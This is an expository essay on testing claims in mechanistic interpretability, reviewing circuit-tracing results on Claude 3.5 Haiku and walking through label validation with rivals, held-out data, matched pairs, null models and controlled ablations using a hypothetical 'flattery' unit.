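The most ambitious circuit claims come from two Anthropic papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a set of up to 30 million features to replace the model's layers of neurons. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the answer. Pruning the graph typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained.

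The model completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The researchers labelled features by hand, using the texts that activated them, the tokens they promoted and the features they connected to. They combined related features into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". No automatic method gave them all the groupings they needed, so they chose groups according to the question they were asking. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the "Michael Jordan" group even though it was more active on the word "synergy".

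The Dallas graph suggested that the model first works out the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues had already fixed the labels and groups when they tested this by suppressing each group in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, which predicts exactly that answer. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", which suggests that the model uses a shortcut as well.

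Many of the other checks were less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features, looked at the direction of the effect, and used whichever range of layers gave the largest effect. In a more systematic test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

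Addition shows how a plausible explanation can go beyond the evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the ones place. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are successes. Those cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how common it is. For example, the model seemed to choose a rhyming word before starting the line in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, it may not have planned, or the replacement features may have failed to capture the plan.

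The labels were unreliable even for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. On 36 + 59, both labels fit the features before and after it in the circuit equally well. Distinguishing the labels requires a different sum, such as 37 + 58, which also ends in 5 but adds numbers ending in 7 and 8.

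## How to test a label

Testing a label mostly means finding inputs, such as the sum 37 + 58, on which the label and its rivals predict different activations. A full test takes several steps because each step catches a different mistake.

| Step | Mistake it catches | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the label and its rivals in advance | Stretching the label to fit the results | Response and use |
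| Use new data | A label that fits only the examples behind it | Response and use |
| Sample the whole activation range | A label that fits only the strongest activations | Response and use |
| Build matched pairs | Crediting the concept with the effect of something that accompanies it | Response and use |
| Compare with null models | Crediting training with something a random network also has | Any claim that the network learned the concept |
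| Intervene, with matched random units as controls | Mistaking an idle unit, or one whose removal does general damage, for the network's signal | Use only |

Suppose a researcher finds a unit in a language model whose twenty top-activating examples all show somebody paying undeserved compliments. She labels it "flattery".

### Rivals, new data and weak activations

She first writes down that the label covers praise of a person that goes well beyond what they have earned. She then lists simpler explanations. The most serious is "praise words", since flattery is full of words like "brilliant". Another is "poor work", because people often flatter when there is little to praise. She also decides that an activation above 1 counts as active, and that she will drop the label if the unit activates more strongly on the flattering text in fewer than 30 of 40 matched pairs. If she left these decisions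 until later, she might respond to a disappointing result by changing the label to "social warmth".

Inputs that resemble the top examples but leave the unit inactive are a good source of rival labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) showed such inputs to the model that wrote labels for 200 units in an image network. Of the 600 labels, 529 were different, compared with 390 when the model saw only active examples. More specific labels are easier to prove wrong, though they are not always more accurate.

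A label should be scored on data that was not used to write it, as Oikarinen and colleagues insist, so the original twenty passages cannot count as evidence. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) lacks this separation. It used 85 prompts to pick features for contradictions and other kinds of statement from a pool of 16,384, then displayed their activity on the same prompts. The paper rightly calls the chosen features candidates and does not claim to have found "paradox neurons".

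The researcher collects 100,000 new passages from a different source. She samples passages from each part of the unit's activation range and has two people judge them without seeing the activations.

| Activation | Passages | Judged | Flattery | Estimated total of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 200 | 50 | 46 | 184 |
| 3 to 6 | 600 | 50 | 38 | 456 |
| 1 to 3 | 1,200 | 50 | 26 | 624 |
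| Below 1 | 98,000 | 980 | 2 | 200 |

The label fits 92% of the strongest new examples but only 52% of the weakest active ones. It covers 1,264 of the 2,000 active passages, a recall of 0.63. Its precision is 1,264/1,464, or 0.86, but this figure is uncertain because it depends on two passages in the bottom row. Allowing for chance in that count alone, the precision could be from 0.64 to 0.98. Judging more inactive passages would narrow the range more than judging more active ones.

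Suppose praise words occur in about 1,700 of the active passages and 5,900 of the inactive ones. The rival then has better recall than "flattery" but a precision of only 0.22, which rules out its simplest version. Someone could still argue that the unit responds only to the most lavish praise words, which flatterers use more than anyone else.

### Matched pairs

To settle this, she keeps the words the same and changes only whether they are flattery. She writes 40 pairs of conversations in which a student shares an essay and receives a reply. Within each pair the reply is identical, but the essay is excellent in one conversation and full of mistakes in the other, so "This is brilliant" is fair praise in the first and flattery in the second. She records the unit's activity only on the words of the reply, then repeats the test with other replies.

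| Reply | Average activation after a good essay | Average activation after a poor essay |
|---|---|---|
| "This is brilliant" | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| "I'd send this to a publisher today" | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| "The second paragraph needs work" | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If "praise words" were the right label, activations would be equal across the top row and low in the second row, where the reply contains no praise words, but neither is the case. If "poor work" were right, activations would be high throughout the right-hand column, but they are not high in the bottom row. With the first reply, the unit was more active on the flattering version in 37 of the 40 pairs. If the essay made no difference, a count of 37 or more would occur about once in 100 million tries.

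That probability, however small, is evidence only against the rival labels that the pairs control for. Calling a poor essay brilliant is false as well as flattering, so the label "false statement" predicts the same top row. She can test that rival with a reply that is false but unflattering, such as one telling the student that an essay about Rome is about whales.

Edits can also change more than intended, so they need checking. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, edits a suspected shortcut out of a text and keeps the original and edited texts as a pair only if a language model confirms that the correct answer has not changed. On one task, one of the ten shortcuts tested had no confirmed effect, but only 27 pairs for that shortcut passed the check, and a test on so few pairs could easily miss a small effect.

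Simple cues, such as particular words, often explain a feature's activity better than the concept in its label. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this made 45% to 90% of the features significantly more active. Some increases were small, but the result is a serious problem for a "reasoning" label because the altered text contained no more reasoning than before.

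For the features that passed, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was ordinary text that should activate the feature if it detects only a pattern of speech, and the other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. The model found both kinds for many features, some of which responded to openings such as "Let's break down". Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 features they examined as a genuine reasoning feature.

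This is good evidence against the labels as written, but the test is very strict. The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a search that long might find a few exceptions to almost any label. Running the same search on units with a known meaning would show how often it rejects a correct label.

### Counterfactual images in brain research

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they look for the part of the brain that represents a concept. They usually look for the places that respond most strongly to pictures of it. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on 260 visual concepts, using brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs.

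One study tested each concept with generated pictures that contained it, pictures of related things, and edited copies from which an image model had removed the concept. For example, one edit replaced the writing on a sign with shapes. A region counted as specific only if it responded more strongly to the concept than to the related pictures and edits that activated it most. A region that earlier work had linked to surfing failed this test, probably because it responds to water, people or the surfer's posture.

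In one participant, 73.4% of the regions chosen for strong activation failed the test and 26.6% passed. When Golbari and colleagues selected regions for specificity instead, 38.7% of the 260 concepts had a region that passed, 23% had one that failed, and the remaining 38% had no reported region. About 37% of the reported regions still failed on new pictures.

The 73.4% failure rate reflects the test as well as the old method. A model predicted the responses to the generated pictures from each participant's other scans, because those responses were never recorded. The test compares each picture with its most effective edit, so one poor edit can make a good region fail. In real scans, regions from an activation-based method responded more to the concept than to related things, by 0.27 on the study's scale, compared with 0.71 for the new method. That comparison covers only each method's best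 50 concepts, but it suggests that the failure rate might be lower on measured responses.

The same design works better in neural networks, because a researcher can run any edited input through the network and read the exact activation. We can infer little about single neurons in a network from the study's failure rate, because each brain region consisted of 100 small volumes of tissue, each containing a great many cells. The study also did not alter brain activity, so it tested only what a region responds to, not how the brain uses that response. Researchers can test how a network uses a unit far more freely, because they can switch any unit off and back on.

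Brain research also lacks units whose labels are known for certain. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, notes that researchers have to check a description with further experiments. Golbari and colleagues used well-established brain areas as a partial substitute for known labels. Of the 100 volumes most specific to faces, 90% lay inside the known face areas, and of the 100 most specific to places, 74% lay inside the known place areas.

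### Null models and ablation

The matched pairs support the claim that the unit responds to flattery. To find out whether training produced that response, the researcher repeats her whole procedure on 20 copies of the model that keep the trained embeddings but have random weights above them. In each copy, she finds the unit that best fits "flattery" on the original text, then tests it on the 40 pairs. These units respond more strongly to the flattering version in 14 to 26 pairs, compared with 37 for the trained unit. Since none of the 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, about 0.048.

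To test the use claim, she chooses a task that should depend on a flattery signal. She shows the model 400 new conversations, half of them with flattering replies, and asks whether each reply is flattery. Normally the model answers "yes" for 90% of the flattering replies and 10% of the sincere ones. When she holds the unit at its average activation, these figures fall to 66% and 9%. As expected if the label is right, the model misses more of the flattery, while its answers to questions about spelling in the same conversations hardly change.

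She then ablates 99 other units from the same layer in the same way. She picks these at random from units that are about as active as the flattery unit on the 400 conversations and have outgoing weights of similar size. Without this matching, most of the controls would be nearly inactive and removing them would do almost nothing, so the flattery unit would stand out merely for being active.

The largest drop among the 99 controls is 7 percentage points, compared with 24 for the flattery unit, so

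p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01

With 99 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, however large the effect. A Bonferroni correction for 20 labels would require p to be below 0.0025, which takes at least 400 controls.

The model still recognises 66% of the flattery, so this unit is only one of the signals it uses. A claim that the unit also makes the model flatter its users would be about a trait, and would need its own controls.

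An ablation can mislead even with good controls. Kumar and Ahuja point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that setting a concept to a fixed value may not remove all of it and may disturb other concepts. A better test of the flattery unit would use a matched pair of conversations, one with a good essay and one with a poor essay. If the label is right, copying the unit's activation from the poor-essay conversation into the good-essay one should make the model more likely to call the reply flattery.

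### Automated tests and their guarantees

Few researchers could do all this by hand for thousands of units. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates much of it for language models with four scores. Three concern what the unit responds to. "Clarity" measures whether text written from the label activates the unit, "responsiveness" measures whether natural text containing the concept activates it more than other text does, and "purity" measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept. The fourth score, "faithfulness", concerns how the model uses the unit. It measures how much more often the model writes about the concept when an experimenter changes the unit's activation.

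Separate scores help show what is wrong with a label. One feature responded to "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity, and only its low clarity score showed that it was too vague to produce the right text. When Puri and colleagues selected the neurons with the best simulation scores, clarity and responsiveness improved slightly and purity got worse.

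The faithfulness score is the best result from several intervention strengths. Trying several strengths makes a high score more likely by chance, so the score needs a comparison with random units tested at the same strengths.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels for neurons in image networks by checking whether new pictures generated from a label activate the neuron. The method first keeps only neurons that are far more active on a few images than on a typical one. It then sorts the images that most activate each neuron into groups, labels each group and uses an image generator to make pictures from each label. A label's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe dataset does. One neuron had two candidate labels, "curly dense coat" with a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" with a rate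 of 0.26.

On the network ResNet-50, the labels had an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival method. Much of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard labels whose rates are below the initial average, then average the rest. If two labels have rates of 50% and 90%, discarding the first raises the average from 70% to 90% without improving either label. Before this step, the labels averaged 73%, a fairer figure to compare with 58%.

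Discarding doubtful labels is sensible, but the final score should come from new pictures. Ji and colleagues call their check an intervention, but it changes the input, not the neuron, so it supports a claim about what the neuron responds to. They tested the network's use of neurons separately, by ablating them one at a time. Ablating a neuron that responds to cats' eyes mainly lowered accuracy on cats and their relatives.

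Pictures made from a label also don't show what else activates the unit. Sen Sarma and colleagues, who used web pictures, partly addressed this by including pictures of other things. In their first test, 32 of 64 neurons passed, but a neuron active on every picture would have passed too. In the second test, the "crosswalk" neuron was active on 95% of crosswalk pictures and 23% of other pictures, while the "fence" neuron was active on 100% of fence pictures and 79% of others. Of the 29 neurons that passed both tests, 26 would still pass after a Bonferroni correction for 32 comparisons.

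*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Suppose a method scores C candidate labels on n randomly drawn inputs and chooses the best. A label's true score is the one it would get with unlimited data of the same kind. When the score is accuracy, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every label's measured score is within

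r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

of its true score. The chosen label's true score is then at most 2r below that of the best label on the list. With 1,000 labels, 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.01, so the chosen label is within about 0.02 of the best.

This guarantee is less reassuring for rare concepts, where almost any label has high accuracy. For intersection over union, n counts only the inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present. If there are 500 of these, r rises to 0.10 and the guarantee weakens to 0.21. Adding candidate labels raises r much less than losing data does. With a million labels instead of a thousand, r would rise only to 0.13.

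The paper's term for this property is faithfulness, but the property concerns how well the label matches the unit's activations, so it supports a response claim and not a use claim. The best label on the list may still be a poor one, and the guarantee does not cover different kinds of input.

To measure stability, the paper resamples the probe dataset 100 times and chooses a label each time. It then adds labels to a set, starting with the most common, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 choices. If "flattery" won 60 times and "praise words" 37 times, the researcher would report both. Under certain assumptions, the paper also gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right label. The right label must be on the original list and beat every other label by a clear margin, but the researcher is often trying to find out whether these conditions hold. All 100 samples also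 come from the same dataset, so a bias in it can affect every sample.

### Units whose meaning is known

A test of labels should give the right results on units whose labels nobody disputes. The easiest such units to find are the output neurons of image classifiers. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) scores a label by how reliably generated pictures of what it describes activate a neuron more than ordinary photographs do, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For output neurons in ResNet18, the correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47.

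Some published measures fail a basic check against random concepts. Kumar and Ahuja studied measures of how well a set of concepts explains a classifier's answers. They started with a perfect explanation, taken from the classifier's own final layer, then replaced it with random concepts. One version of an existing measure trains a small network to turn concepts into answers. That network reproduced the classifier's top answer 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 98% of the time from the random one. The measure's score therefore depends partly on what the small network learns.

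Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations built from known features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 such features, some of which occur together or only when a broader feature is present. Korznikov and colleagues had already found that autoencoders could reconstruct simpler artificial data while missing most of its features. When they repeated the experiment on this more realistic data, one BatchTopK autoencoder explained 80% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was only 0.32. Their earlier result therefore did not depend on the features being independent.

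Even when the features are unknown, a researcher may know which of two autoencoders should score higher, for example because one has trained longer. Chanin tested autoencoders throughout their training on a real language model and found that, at some settings, their scores on two standard tests fell as training continued.

Units whose concept is already known are often easier to label than the ones researchers care about. Output neurons may match single concepts unusually well, and planted features are separate directions by design, but real concepts may not be. A test is therefore more useful when the known unit resembles the one in question.

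For "flattery", the researcher can build a unit that counts praise words. In a collection of fan letters, perhaps 17 of its top 20 passages would look like flattery, so a test based on top examples would wrongly label it "flattery". In her matched pairs, the unit would activate equally on "This is brilliant" whether it followed a good essay or a poor one.
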